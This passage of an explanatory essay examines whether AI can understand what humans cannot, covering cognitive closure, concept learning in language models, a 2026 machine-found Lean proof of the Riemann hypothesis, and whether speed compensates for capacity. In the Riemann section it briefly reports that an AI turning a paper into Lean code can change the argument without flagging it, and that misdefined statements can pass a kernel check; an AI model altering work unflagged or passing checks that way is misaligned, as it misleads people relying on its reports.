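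Boudry and colleagues also argue that it is misleading to ask what a single unaided brain can do. People have notebooks, computers, mathematics and each other, and they can combine these in new ways with no obvious limit. Anyone who declares a mystery permanent would therefore have to show that no combination of tools, including future ones, could help. It is reasonable to demand this of McGinn, who claims to know that people will never solve the problem, but the demand doesn't work as a defence of Deutsch, because nobody can show that the right tools will always turn up either. Boudry and colleagues don't claim that they will, and they accept that people may never fully understand some theories.

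Tools also help with some limits more than others. A notebook makes up for a poor memory, but it is less clear that one could supply a concept its owner cannot form. The best evidence that tools can do this comes from mathematics, which gave people concepts, such as amplitudes, that perception never would have.

### Would an AI inherit human closure?

If McGinn is right that people can't form some concept that a true theory requires, then the source of an AI's ideas may determine whether it can understand that theory, although the source makes no difference on Deutsch's view of human minds. An AI trained on human text might be unable to form the same concept.

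The case for inheritance is clearest if learning means combining concepts that the learner already has. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, describe a model of how children learn words that works in this way. A child who starts with the concepts of causing, going and up can build the concept of lifting, since to lift something is to cause it to go up. Let $H$ be the basic concepts of human minds, and let $B(H)$ be everything that anyone could ever build from them. If a machine's basic concepts $M$ all come from human text, then $M$ lies within $B(H)$, and so does anything the machine builds:

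$$M \subseteq B(H) \;\Rightarrow\; B(M) \subseteq B(H).$$

The machine would then be as unable as people are to understand a concept outside $B(H)$, even if it read more text or read it faster.

This yields a version of the bound argument that even McGinn could accept. It allows that people might understand only a small part of what can be explained, as long as the machine could understand no more than that part. But it requires a strong form of the origin premise, which says that the machine's concepts, and not just its training text, came from people.

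It also ignores size. $B(H)$ includes combinations of any length, but no person can hold a concept with a million parts in mind. Rule and Piantadosi think that people probably can't gain expressive power in theory, because human minds can already represent any computation, but that memory and other resources severely limit them in practice. If so, the basic concepts in $H$ are enough to build any concept that a computation can capture, and McGinn's kind of closure could apply only to concepts that no computation can capture. The limits that mattered would be limits of size, which a machine could exceed using only human concepts.

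### Or would it escape?

A language model can learn from our words without learning our way of forming concepts. Fodor's own theory of learning suggests this. He held that people learn a concept by testing guesses about it, so they must already be able to think of the right guess. On this view, learning can never add to what a mind can express, just as no program written in Python can add to what Python can express. Rule and Piantadosi note that the same reasoning covers neural networks. Training selects a set of weights, but the network's structure determines in advance which sets are possible.

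Fodor meant this as an argument for limits, but it makes an AI less likely to inherit ours. If a network's structure determines which concepts it could have, training on human text only selects among them. That structure differs from a brain's, so there is no obvious reason why the network should lack the same concepts that people lack. Training will favour concepts that people have, because those help to predict what people write, but it will also favour any other concept that helps with prediction.

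Researchers have found many human concepts inside language models, such as sentiment and truth. These findings are limited evidence that models inherit their concepts from people because, as Pierucci and colleagues point out, most of the methods start from a concept that people chose and then look for it in the model. Such a search reveals little about any other concepts the model may have. Different models may also come to represent the world in similar ways as they improve, but Pierucci and colleagues note that they could then all share a distinction that people can't express.

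Pierucci and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that a model could draw many distinctions that have no description. In an idealised model with infinitely many internal states, there are more ways to divide up the states than there are finite descriptions, so most of the divisions can't be described. But a real model runs on a computer with finitely many states, where every distinction has a description, even if it is only a list of the states on one side. That list might be too long to read, so the limit is again one of size. Pierucci and colleagues accept that their argument doesn't show that trained models use any distinctions of this kind, and they treat that as an open question for experiments. Researchers could locate a pattern in a model, switch it on and off and measure the effects without knowing what it meant.

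An AI could more plausibly escape the limits of human concepts if it learned from something other than text. DNA sequences and raw telescope measurements reflect human categories only in how people chose and recorded the data. The rewards in reinforcement learning need not depend on human concepts either. *If Anyone Builds It* makes the weaker claim that an AI could learn our general habits of reasoning and apply them with fewer mistakes. Such an AI would still face the kind of cognitive closure McGinn describes, because avoiding mistakes would not supply the missing concept.

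According to McGinn, a mind might solve the problem of consciousness if it could think about brains and experiences the way people think about numbers, without relying on perception or introspection. AI has had its greatest successes in mathematics, but people do mathematics too, and proving theorems about numbers is very different from thinking about pain in that way. A model that has only read about brains and pain gets its concepts from writers who relied on perception and introspection, the combination that McGinn thinks can't solve the problem.

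It is also possible that no mind could solve the problem, which McGinn said would not surprise him. *The Principles of Human-like Conscious Machine* (2025) argues that any system able to represent its own incoming signals will meet the same limit, whereas McGinn thought evolution happened to leave us without the right ability. Such a system builds all its concepts from those signals, so it has nothing more basic with which to explain them. If so, an AI would share our closure even if it had never read any human writing. However, the argument applies only to the basic elements of experience and gives no reason to expect shared limits in physics or mathematics.

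It is therefore reasonable to expect a machine to inherit human limits if it only recombines the concepts in human text, but not if it forms its own concepts from data and feedback. Current models fall somewhere between the two. Even a machine that escaped human limits would probably have others, as Fodor's argument implies, and might fail to grasp things that people find easy. Nor would drawing a distinction that people can't draw be enough to show that it understood more than they do. For example, a model might sort brain scans by a pattern that no neuroscientist could put into words, and use it to predict which patients under anaesthetic were still aware. The model would understand consciousness better than people do only if the pattern also enabled it to explain why those patients were aware.

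## What counts as understanding: the machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. He published it only as code, about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. By the next day several checking programs had accepted it. People now know that the hypothesis is true, but *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

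The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood family, lie on a single line, the complex numbers with real part 1/2. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers, and as Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the hypothesis gives the best possible control over how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. If $\pi(x)$ is the number of primes up to $x$ and $\mathrm{li}(x)$ is the standard estimate of it, the hypothesis is equivalent to

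$$|\pi(x)-\mathrm{li}(x)|\le C\sqrt{x}\,\log x$$

for some constant $C$ and every $x$ from 2 upwards. For primes below a million, the estimate is about 78,628 and the true number is 78,498.

Knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true is very useful even without an explanation of why. Yates points out that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...". The new proof made all of these results unconditional at once, without anyone having to understand it.

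Alpöge had guided the work for months, but he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett). He had not yet mastered much of the mathematics in the argument, and he thought it would be wrong to post a huge document that nobody could read. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Alpöge said written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, enough to fill more than 800 books of 300 pages each.

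### How the proof passed its checks

A proof in Lean starts from a few axioms, and a small program called the kernel accepts each step only if it follows by fixed rules from what came before. This makes mistakes in the reasoning very unlikely, but other errors are still possible. For example, if someone defined "zeta function" to mean a much simpler function, proved an easy fact about it, and called the result the Riemann hypothesis, the kernel would accept the proof.

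Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Buzzard had described how to guard against this in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the Xena blog. OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45 percent of them with some Lean code, and Buzzard wanted to explain how far to trust such code when an AI wrote it. He proposed four questions to ask: whether the formal statement matches the one mathematicians care about, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement or only something with the same name, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's kernel.

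*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) answered all four within a day. Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, and two separate tools confirmed that its final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a further check at the University of Waterloo, in which an independent kernel checked 1,484,729 definitions and results and found no errors.

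None of these people had to follow the argument. In *When science communicators spread misinformation*, sunshowers (2026) considers this the whole purpose of a formal system. The astrophysicist Angela Collier had joked online that nobody could check a 250,000-page proof. sunshowers replied that people can, because Lean lets them be sure that a result is valid without understanding it, whereas mathematicians had nearly always gained the assurance and the understanding together.

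The number of lines is also a weaker measure of difficulty than it seems. Specialists have understood a proof of Fermat's last theorem since the 1990s, when Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor published it in about 130 pages. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Claude took 11 days to turn a proof of the theorem into 13 million lines of Lean. A Lean proof must include every step, however trivial, and build on the small part of mathematics that people have already formalised, whereas a human paper can cite centuries of earlier work. So 17 million lines of Lean might contain an argument that specialists could one day teach in a graduate course.

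### The rival human proof

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a human proof also seemed within reach. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) posted a 940-page draft in which Alessandro Masullo claimed to prove the same generalised form of the hypothesis, which covers a large family of relatives of the zeta function. Masullo had written it without any AI. Another Stanford mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been studying the draft for months and thought it looked good so far. The plan had been for Masullo to spend a year at Stanford polishing the writing, but Vakil now thought it best to release the draft at once.

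If the draft had held up, it would have been excellent evidence that people could prove this theorem unaided, in a form they could read. According to Torres, Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument depends on one unproved step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

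Many of the 293 errors may be repairable, but the unproved step is true exactly when the hypothesis is true, so proving it is the original problem in another form. Such a reformulation can be useful, because the step may be easier to prove than the hypothesis in its usual form, but until someone proves the step, the draft does not prove the hypothesis.

So the draft doesn't settle whether people could have found a proof, since one failed attempt is little evidence of what mathematicians would have managed in another century or two. It may now be impossible to find out, because any future human proof will come from people who know that the hypothesis is true and can consult a working proof. Even vague knowledge of which methods succeed would help them a great deal.

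### A machine result that people absorbed

By contrast, experts could read all of May's disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, because they already knew the techniques it used. Will Sawin then worked out an explicit value for the exponent. His improvement is the best sign that people had understood the proof, because someone who had only checked that each line followed from the last would not have known which part to strengthen.

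On the day of the Riemann announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao listed three AI-assisted results in order of how "digested" they were, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The first, about the Euler equations for fluids without friction, had both a proof that people could read and a version in Lean. The second, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which add friction, had a proof that Torres describes as readable but incomplete. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean. Alpöge used AI heavily in his work on all three, so they differed in how much had been done to make them intelligible, not in whether a machine was involved.

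### Following every step

On the strictest reading of the bound argument, a result derives from human ideas if a person could reach it from those ideas through a series of steps. The Lean proof meets this condition about as well as anything could. It begins with three standard axioms that people chose, and a trained person could check any single step. Yet someone who managed to check every step might still not understand why the hypothesis is true.

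In 1905, the mathematician Henri Poincaré used chess to explain the difference between checking a proof and understanding it. Someone who knows only how the pieces move can confirm that every move in a game is legal without understanding the game. To understand it, they would need to see, for example, that a player gave up a bishop to win the queen six moves later. Likewise, a reader can agree that each line of a proof follows and still not see why the author chose those steps or which ones mattered most.

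This is a problem for the reach premise, the claim that people can, given enough time, understand whatever derives from ideas they understand. The bound argument depends on understanding in the fuller sense of being able to explain a result and use it in new cases, and no number of small steps guarantees that. The premise would be almost obvious if understanding a conclusion just meant following the steps to it. It could still be true in the fuller sense, but a defender would have to argue that people can always find a way of organising the steps that makes the whole derivation clear, which is a much bolder claim.

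People can also grasp an argument without reading all of it. The standard example is the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with more than a thousand hours of computer time. Their strategy is easy to describe:

1. Suppose that some map needs five colours, and take the smallest such map.
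2. Show that every map must contain at least one arrangement of countries from a certain list.
3. Show that any map containing one of these arrangements can be shrunk, in such a way that a four-colouring of the smaller map gives a four-colouring of the original.
4. The smallest map that needs five colours would then lead to an even smaller one, which is impossible.

The list had well over a thousand arrangements, and the computer did the third step for each. Mathematicians understood the strategy, but they could not read the cases, and nobody could explain why they all worked out.

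### From Tymoczko to the Riemann proof

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting the four colour theorem meant changing what mathematicians count as a proof. He thought a proof had to be convincing, possible to formalise and "surveyable", meaning that a mathematician could read through and check the whole of it. Nobody could survey Appel and Haken's proof. To believe the theorem, a mathematician had to trust that a computer had worked properly, and so rely on the kind of evidence a physicist uses.

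Tymoczko made the point with a story about Martian mathematicians. A genius called Simon arrives among them and proves many new results in the ordinary way. After a while he begins to justify results by saying that he has checked the proof but it is too long to write out. The Martians have learned to trust him, so they accept "Simon says" as a step in their proofs. Tymoczko thought that "by computer" was much the same kind of appeal to authority, though people have better grounds for trusting computers than the Martians had for trusting Simon.

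Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how people check one. He argued that a proof too long for anyone to survey is still a proof, and that the only difficulty is finding out that it is correct. The later history of the theorem mostly supports Teller. In 1997 four mathematicians published a simpler version with 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof that a small kernel could check. This work did much to settle doubts about correctness but much less to explain why every arrangement on the list works out, so a critic could still have complained that understanding was missing.

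De Toffoli and Duede make that complaint about the Riemann proof. They point out that for most of history nobody could prove a theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true, so a proof gave people both certainty and understanding. A proof that people can follow also gives them a reason to believe the theorem without having to trust anyone else. They accept that in practice mathematicians often rely on one another's results, but a person could at least check an intelligible proof alone. They propose counting something as a proof only if people can share it, understand it and gain insight from it.

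They are right about what is missing, but their definition of proof is hard to accept. The theorem is true and the Lean code establishes it, whether or not anyone calls the code a proof. If a proof had to be intelligible, 17 million lines that were not a proof in November could become one next year because somebody had written a good textbook, with no change to the code. It would be simpler to call the code a proof and say that nobody has yet understood it.

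In September, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) had asked a broader question in *After Math*, which was whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess and Go. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem had prompted the question. The comparison is useful because chess and mathematics have different aims. A chess move that nobody can explain can still win the game. The Riemann proof likewise gives mathematicians everything they were after if they only wanted the theorem, but many of them wanted it largely for the ideas they expected to find while proving it.

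Tao (2026) raised this worry on the social network Mastodon a few days before OpenAI's announcement. He wrote that solving the Navier–Stokes problem would make little difference to weather forecasting, where people already know in practice what their computer models can and cannot do. The problem was valuable mainly as a source of further advances, and a solution generated mostly by AI might spoil it for that purpose. Once the answer is known, mathematicians have less reason to spend years developing the ideas a human solution would have required.

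### From a first proof to the right one

Tao described a longer path in a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians in the summer of 2026, which McBurnett quotes. After somebody generates a proof, others still have to explain, referee, publish and finally "canonicalize" it. This last stage gives a theorem "its right proof rather than its first proof", and Tao calls it "the most valuable part of the entire process". Students today, for example, learn a much cleaner version of calculus than Newton had.

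The Riemann proof has gone through these stages out of order. The checking, which usually takes months of expert reading, was over in a day, before anyone had explained the argument. Work on the explanation began at once:

| Date | Attempt to digest the proof |
|---|---|
| 21–22 November | Rubinstein posts a guide, first of 164 pages and then of 265, written with three AI systems |
| 25 November | Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, with Claude, post a rewritten proof, in a readable edition of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000 |
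| By 30 November | Rubinstein adds a 45-page outline of the shorter proof; Jimmie Adriazola, also with Claude, produces a 73-page account; Bartosz Naskręcki builds an interactive map linked to the code |

Sernau's readable edition cuts the proof from 17 million lines to 300,000, and the compact edition, at 76,000 lines, passed all its checks the next day. Such a large and quick reduction suggests that much of the original was padding or repetition. But shortening code doesn't explain it, and the compact edition could be harder to learn from than the readable one.

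The guides explain only part of the proof. Rubinstein's 265 pages derive the hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, and two other estimates proved from known theorems. The guide reduces the main inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright, and relies on the Lean code for parts of the argument. Adriazola's account likewise lists the steps it takes on trust. A reader of either could describe the course of the proof in some detail but would have to rely on the machine for the hardest parts.

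Some of the central idea is already possible to describe. Alpöge says the argument descends from one that Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem in the 1960s, which involved counting the solutions of certain equations. Stepanov's trick was to build a polynomial, of some degree $d$, that equals zero at every solution. If it also touches zero there to order $m$, as $x^3$ does to order 3 at the point $x=0$, then each solution uses up $m$ of the $d$ zeros that the polynomial can have. The number of solutions $N$ therefore satisfies

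$$N\le \frac{d}{m}.$$

A larger $m$ gives a better bound, but this kind of repeated zero depends on derivatives, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. The new proof replaces the repeated zeros with a long chain of operations called theta lifts. From this account, a reader learns what the obstacle was and what got round it, but not why the chain works. That is roughly the gap between Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses and the finished theorem.

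A readable account of the proof must also follow the argument that the checkers accepted. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, examined OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, which came with a written proof and a Lean version, and found that the two did not correspond. An AI that has to turn a paper into code that compiles can change the argument without flagging it. The paper also proves that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical prose in every case, though people can still compare a particular translation with its source. The Riemann proof had no written version at first, so this mismatch could not arise. Every new guide creates the same risk when the formal proof is translated into prose, since a reader could understand 73 clear pages that differ from the proof the checkers accepted.

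Nobody knows how long the rest will take. According to Torres's summary of his comments, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years. Alpöge expects the proof to become much simpler. McBurnett reports Alpöge's view that when mathematicians find something really hard, they have set the problem up badly. If he is right, mathematicians are missing some good definitions, and somebody may find them. The first attempts are too recent to be strong evidence either way.

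### When a group understands

Perhaps no single person will ever grasp the whole proof. According to Torres, Tao's first impression was that it draws on arithmetic geometry and much of the Langlands program, a vast network of links between number theory and other parts of mathematics. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that the argument uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Hardly anybody is an expert in all of that, but a group of specialists might cover it.

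Mathematicians have been in a similar position before. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, and its proof runs to more than 10,000 pages by about a hundred authors. Specialists understood the parts they had worked on, and a few people understood how the parts fitted together. The weakness of this arrangement showed in the early 1980s, when mathematicians announced that the proof was complete although one part had a serious gap. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004 with more than a thousand pages of proof.

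The philosopher John Hardwig discussed a related case in 1985, a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment. He argued that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the community knows it although no member does. Either answer is acceptable for knowledge, because people can pass on a fact by telling one another. Understanding is harder to pass on this way. If a specialist assures a colleague that an estimate holds, the colleague can use it but still won't be able to say why it holds.

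What the group can do together therefore matters. Suppose a student asks why the Riemann proof needs such a long chain of theta lifts, or what would go wrong with a shorter one. A group that understands the proof could send the question to the right specialist and relate the answer to the rest of the argument. A thousand people who had each checked one part of the code could only report that their part was correct. By this test, the people who worked on the classification understood most of their proof, and nobody yet understands the Riemann proof as well.

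The ninety people who examined Masullo's draft passed a small version of the test. They found that the argument failed and worked out why by tracing the problem to a single step. But their coding agents did much of the work, so it isn't clear that the people would have understood the failure without them. If groups like this one eventually understand the Riemann proof, a defender of the bound argument can count that as humanity's achievement only if the people could explain the proof without the machines.

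### Does the machine understand the proof?

The Riemann proof is evidence of superhuman understanding only if Claude understands it. Finding the proof doesn't show that it does, because a program could in principle try steps at random, keep whatever Lean accepted and eventually prove anything provable. In practice, random search could not find a proof of this size, so Claude must have been good at telling which steps were promising. But chess programs can also tell good moves from bad ones, and people disagree about whether that amounts to knowing why they are good.

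The evidence that Claude can use the proof's ideas in new cases is fairly strong. Alpöge says Claude chose the length of the chain of theta lifts, a choice he expected to astonish other mathematicians. With Sernau's team, Claude then rewrote the whole proof at a small fraction of its length, which is hard to do without some grasp of what the argument needs. McBurnett reports that within ten days the company Axiom had extended the method to another large family of functions, though its result still assumed three published theorems that nobody had yet formalised. People directed all this work and deserve some of the credit.

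The evidence that Claude can explain the proof is weaker. Alpöge reported that the first theorem in the enormous written version began with the observation that a number other than one half must be either more or less than one half. This fits Tao's complaint, relayed by McBurnett, that AI systems tend to dwell on trivial points and hurry past the interesting ones. Rubinstein's guide, written with help from Claude and two other systems, still left the main inequality unproved. Plenty of mathematicians understand their own theorems but explain them badly. Still, it is hard for others to distinguish an expert who can't explain a result from a lucky guesser, and a clear explanation would be the best way to do so.

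It is also unclear what "Claude" refers to. When Anthropic formalised Fermat's last theorem, dozens of copies of the model worked on different parts at once. If they worked on the Riemann proof in a similar way, each copy may have handled one piece and left its results in files for the others. The machine would then be in the position of the mathematicians who classified the finite simple groups, or possibly of the thousand people who each confirmed one part. Someone could find out by giving a fresh copy the finished proof and asking it the student's question about the chain. Experts could then test the answer on simpler cases where they know what a shorter chain would do.

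If neither Claude nor anyone else can answer questions like that, the theorem is unexplained knowledge, much like a pronouncement from the oracle that Heidari and Mohseni imagined, but with a certificate. Neither people nor the machine would understand the proof, so the machine would not be ahead of people in understanding it. If Claude can answer them, a machine that learned from human writing understands something that no person yet does. Even then, people had had only two weeks with the proof by early December, and the bound argument has always allowed for the machine understanding something first.

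## Whether enough time makes up for less capacity

The bound argument allows a machine to understand something first, as long as people could catch up given enough time. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave a reason to doubt that time is always enough. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

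Vinge expected that extra time would not make up for less capacity. He called a mind that thinks like ours but faster "weakly superhuman", and thought that strong superhumanity would require more than speed. He added that a sped-up dog might do better if somebody cleverly rewired its mind first. In *David Deutsch*, his podcast interview with Patel, Deutsch says that a dog caught in a bush can only shake itself, because it has no concept of making matters worse for a moment in order to get out. Speeding up the dog would make it shake itself faster but would not give it that concept.

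In an online discussion of the same comparison, Allsop (1998) objected that the molecules on the early Earth were less intelligent than a dog, yet in time they produced both dogs and people. But evolution did this by building new kinds of brain, which is closer to Vinge's rewiring than to giving one mind more time. Human history falls somewhere in between, because our brains have changed little since the Stone Age, but each generation starts with concepts that earlier ones had to invent. The bound argument therefore depends on whether inherited concepts can make up for whatever human brains lack.

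### Faster, more numerous or better

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three ways a mind could outdo people. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, a speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and is best at jobs that can be split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice can't do at all, even if it is no faster.

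The bound argument rules out quality superintelligence in an AI built from human ideas, but not greater speed or numbers. According to the summary, electronic components could be ten million times faster than neurons, and a mind that ran faster by that factor would get through Vinge's thousand years in under an hour.

Bostrom also thinks that each form could eventually build the others, so all three could indirectly do the same tasks. The difference between them therefore matters less for getting things done than for understanding, which does not automatically pass from a machine to its builders. If Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, people would have proved it indirectly, because they built Claude, but they might still be unable to say why it is true.

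### Only speed and memory

Deutsch told Patel that the brain can run any program, limited only by speed and memory, and that people can add as much of both as any other being could have. If somebody built a computer that thought faster than a brain, people could use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Deutsch argues that even if mathematical insight or love needed special hardware in the brain, that hardware would work by sending signals to other parts, so an artificial device that computed the same signals could do its job.

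Deutsch thinks intricate changes to an ape's neurons could give it a human intellect. He and Vinge therefore agree that animals fall short of people mainly because they lack the right program, which extra speed would not provide. But Vinge thinks there may be better programs than ours, while Deutsch thinks no program could explain anything ours can't.

Patel wasn't convinced that the human program is so special. He described a cat that climbs onto a countertop and jumps at a door handle, without having seen any other animal open a door that way. If cats have a limited form of creativity, people might have a limited form too. Deutsch replied that a cat's genes could supply a program flexible enough to deal with a door handle as well as a branch, and that cats can't tell stories. He may be right about cats, but a more capable mind could say the same about people, and Deutsch gives no test that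 would show the claim was wrong.

Patel also pointed out that identical twins raised in different families get similar IQ scores, with a correlation of about 0.8. He took this as evidence that people's hardware differs. Deutsch answered that some trait nobody has measured might lead adults to treat both twins alike. Even if Patel is right, test scores don't show what a person could never understand, because they depend partly on how much someone can do in a limited time.

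Hal Finney suggested a better test in an online discussion that Bostrom (1997) quotes. He thought an average person would never come up with general relativity, however long they had. His test was to give such a person very hard puzzles and unlimited time. If they kept solving more as the months passed, they would seem to differ from a genius in speed. If they stopped improving, the difference would look more like one of capacity.

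The computer scientist Scott Aaronson takes Deutsch's side in *The Singularity Is Far*, a blog post that compares minds with simple machines. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states and nothing to write on. It can check whether an even number of lights are on in a row of any length, but it can't check whether every formula has as many closing brackets as opening ones, because a long enough formula can have more open brackets than the machine has states to count them. With unlimited paper and the right rules, such a machine can become a universal computer, and no further addition will let it compute anything new. Aaronson concludes that a superhuman AI would be beyond us only in the sense that we would have to replay its history "in extreme slow motion".

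Aaronson has also conjectured that a reasonably intelligent person could understand any possible AI if somebody slowed it down enough, but that the slowdown factor might be something like $10^{20}$. A person would then need about three trillion years, more than 200 times the age of the universe, to follow one second of the AI's thinking.

### Carrying out a program without grasping it

The comparison with universal computers has an awkward consequence, because it seems to work for dogs as well. Bostrom (1997), in *Genius dogs*, pointed out that anyone of normal intelligence could act as a universal computer, given enough scrap paper, time and patience. He then gave a deliberately silly recipe for getting twenty poodles to do the same:

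1. Train each poodle to respond to coloured lights by pushing with a paw, so that it can carry out the basic steps of a Turing machine.
2. Copy the dogs' brains onto an enormous computer, where they can run back and forth along a virtual tape that has their instructions written on it.
3. Take the most common response as the output, since the dogs won't all get bored and make mistakes at the same moment, and correct any dog that disagrees.
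4. Give them a program for a genius to run.

If this worked, the kennel would produce works of genius. But when others objected, Bostrom readily agreed that only the whole system would be superintelligent, not the dogs. In the same discussion, Sandberg (1997) wrote that a dog simulated on a computer would remain a dog, even if it lived for thousands of years.

The philosopher John Searle had used a similar idea in 1980 to argue that computers can't understand language just by running a program. Degrees of Clarity's *Computational Complexity in the Chinese Room* describes a person in a sealed room who receives squiggles that mean nothing to them. In Searle's story, the squiggles are Chinese writing, and an English rulebook tells the person which ones to send back. The rules are so good that readers outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker. Searle's point was that the person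 follows the whole program without understanding a word of Chinese.

The best-known reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the person is only one part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook, do everything in their head and still not understand Chinese. Philosophers still argue about whether the system understands, but both sides can agree that the person following the rules doesn't. The bound argument requires the person to understand, so the fact that people can carry out any program doesn't support it, whether or not Searle was right about computers.

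Suppose a language model has 100 billion weights and uses each of them once to produce the next word. Someone who did one multiplication every ten seconds, day and night, would need about 32,000 years per word. If the model was explaining a theorem, this person would eventually have the explanation on paper, but they would have learned nothing about the theorem from doing the multiplications and would still have to read the explanation like anybody else.

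Deutsch could fairly reply that people do not have to follow rules blindly. A person who does the same calculation many times may notice a pattern, name it and ask why it occurs, whereas a poodle will only push the next button. This difference is a much better reason for optimism than the universality of computers. It also means that how much extra time helps depends on how well a mind can turn many small steps into a few ideas.

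### About four things at once

Working memory is what a person can keep in mind and use at one moment. In an influential 2001 review, the psychologist Nelson Cowan put its limit at about four items for a typical adult. Items can differ greatly in size because people can group small pieces of information into larger ones, which psychologists call chunking. Few people can repeat 191419391969 after hearing it once as twelve separate digits, but it is easy to remember as the years 1914, 1939 and 1969.

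With practice, people can use chunking to remember much more. In 1980 K. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon described a student, a keen runner, who practised repeating strings of digits for more than 230 hours. He went from 7 digits to 79, largely by treating groups of digits as running times. When the researchers switched to letters, he could repeat only about six. He had learned a very good way to remember numbers, apparently without increasing his underlying memory capacity.

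Chunks can also contain other chunks. If each idea summarises four simpler ones, then $d$ layers cover $4^d$ basic items. Twelve layers cover

$$4^{12} = 16{,}777{,}216,$$

which is close to the number of lines in the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In principle, someone could understand an argument of that size without ever thinking about more than four things at once. They could start with four main ideas, then ask what each depends on, and so on down to single lines. Students learn large subjects in roughly this way.

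Extra time makes up for less capacity only if the material divides into parts that a person can consider separately. In a 2005 study, Graeme Halford and colleagues tested material that doesn't, by asking people to interpret graphs of several factors that affected one another. For example, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, but by an amount that depends on the flavour and the icing. Participants had to consider all the factors together. They did noticeably worse with four factors than with three, and no better than chance with five.

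A person can record all five factors in a notebook, and a statistician can calculate how they combine. But the person still has to understand how the factors affect one another, and a notebook doesn't increase the number they can consider at once. Current language models can draw on hundreds of thousands of words at once when they produce the next one. Their designers did not have to limit them to four items, so this is one of the more plausible differences in capacity between them and people. If some truth depended on fifty factors that all affected one another, and nobody could find a way to separate them, a machine might grasp it as a whole while people could only confirm it piece by piece.

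It isn't clear that there are important truths of this kind. An expert may see one familiar pattern where a beginner struggles to keep track of five separate factors, and much of the history of mathematics consists of finding definitions that make a complicated subject simple. This is a reason to expect that people can understand more than they do now, but it doesn't prove that they can understand everything, because no one can show that such a definition always exists.

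### How long the reading takes

The Riemann proof gives an idea of how long people might need just to read what machines produce. The table is based on an assumed pace of 10 seconds per line and 2,000 hours of reading a year. The two shorter versions are the editions of Anthropic's rewrite that Rubinstein lists.

| Version of the proof | Lines | Reading time | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 million | about 47,000 hours | 24 years |
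| Readable edition | 300,000 | about 830 hours | 5 months |
| Compact edition | 76,000 | about 210 hours | 5 weeks |

Twenty-four years is less than a career, so one determined person could read the original proof. They might not understand it, though, because by the final year they would have forgotten most of what they read in the first, and ten seconds a line is enough to check that the line looks reasonable but not to think about why it is there.

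The shorter versions help far more than faster reading could. Someone reading twice as fast would still need 12 years for the original, whereas the compact edition cuts the work by a factor of more than 200. It also has 794 files instead of the original's 175,187, so five layers of chunks would cover them if the files grouped well. A proof's length may therefore reflect how somebody first wrote it more than how much time people need to understand it.

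### Why extra speed runs out

The time needed to solve some problems grows so fast with their size that extra time can't practically make up for less capacity. Deutsch acknowledged this when he told Patel that many cases of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, would take anyone longer than the age of the universe to solve.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) explains why philosophers should pay more attention to such limits. Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, $n$. Multiplying two $n$-digit numbers by the school method takes about $n^2$ steps, so doubling the number of digits quadruples the work. If a method takes $2^n$ steps, adding one digit doubles the work. At $n = 1{,}000$, the first method takes about a million steps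 and the second takes more than $10^{300}$.

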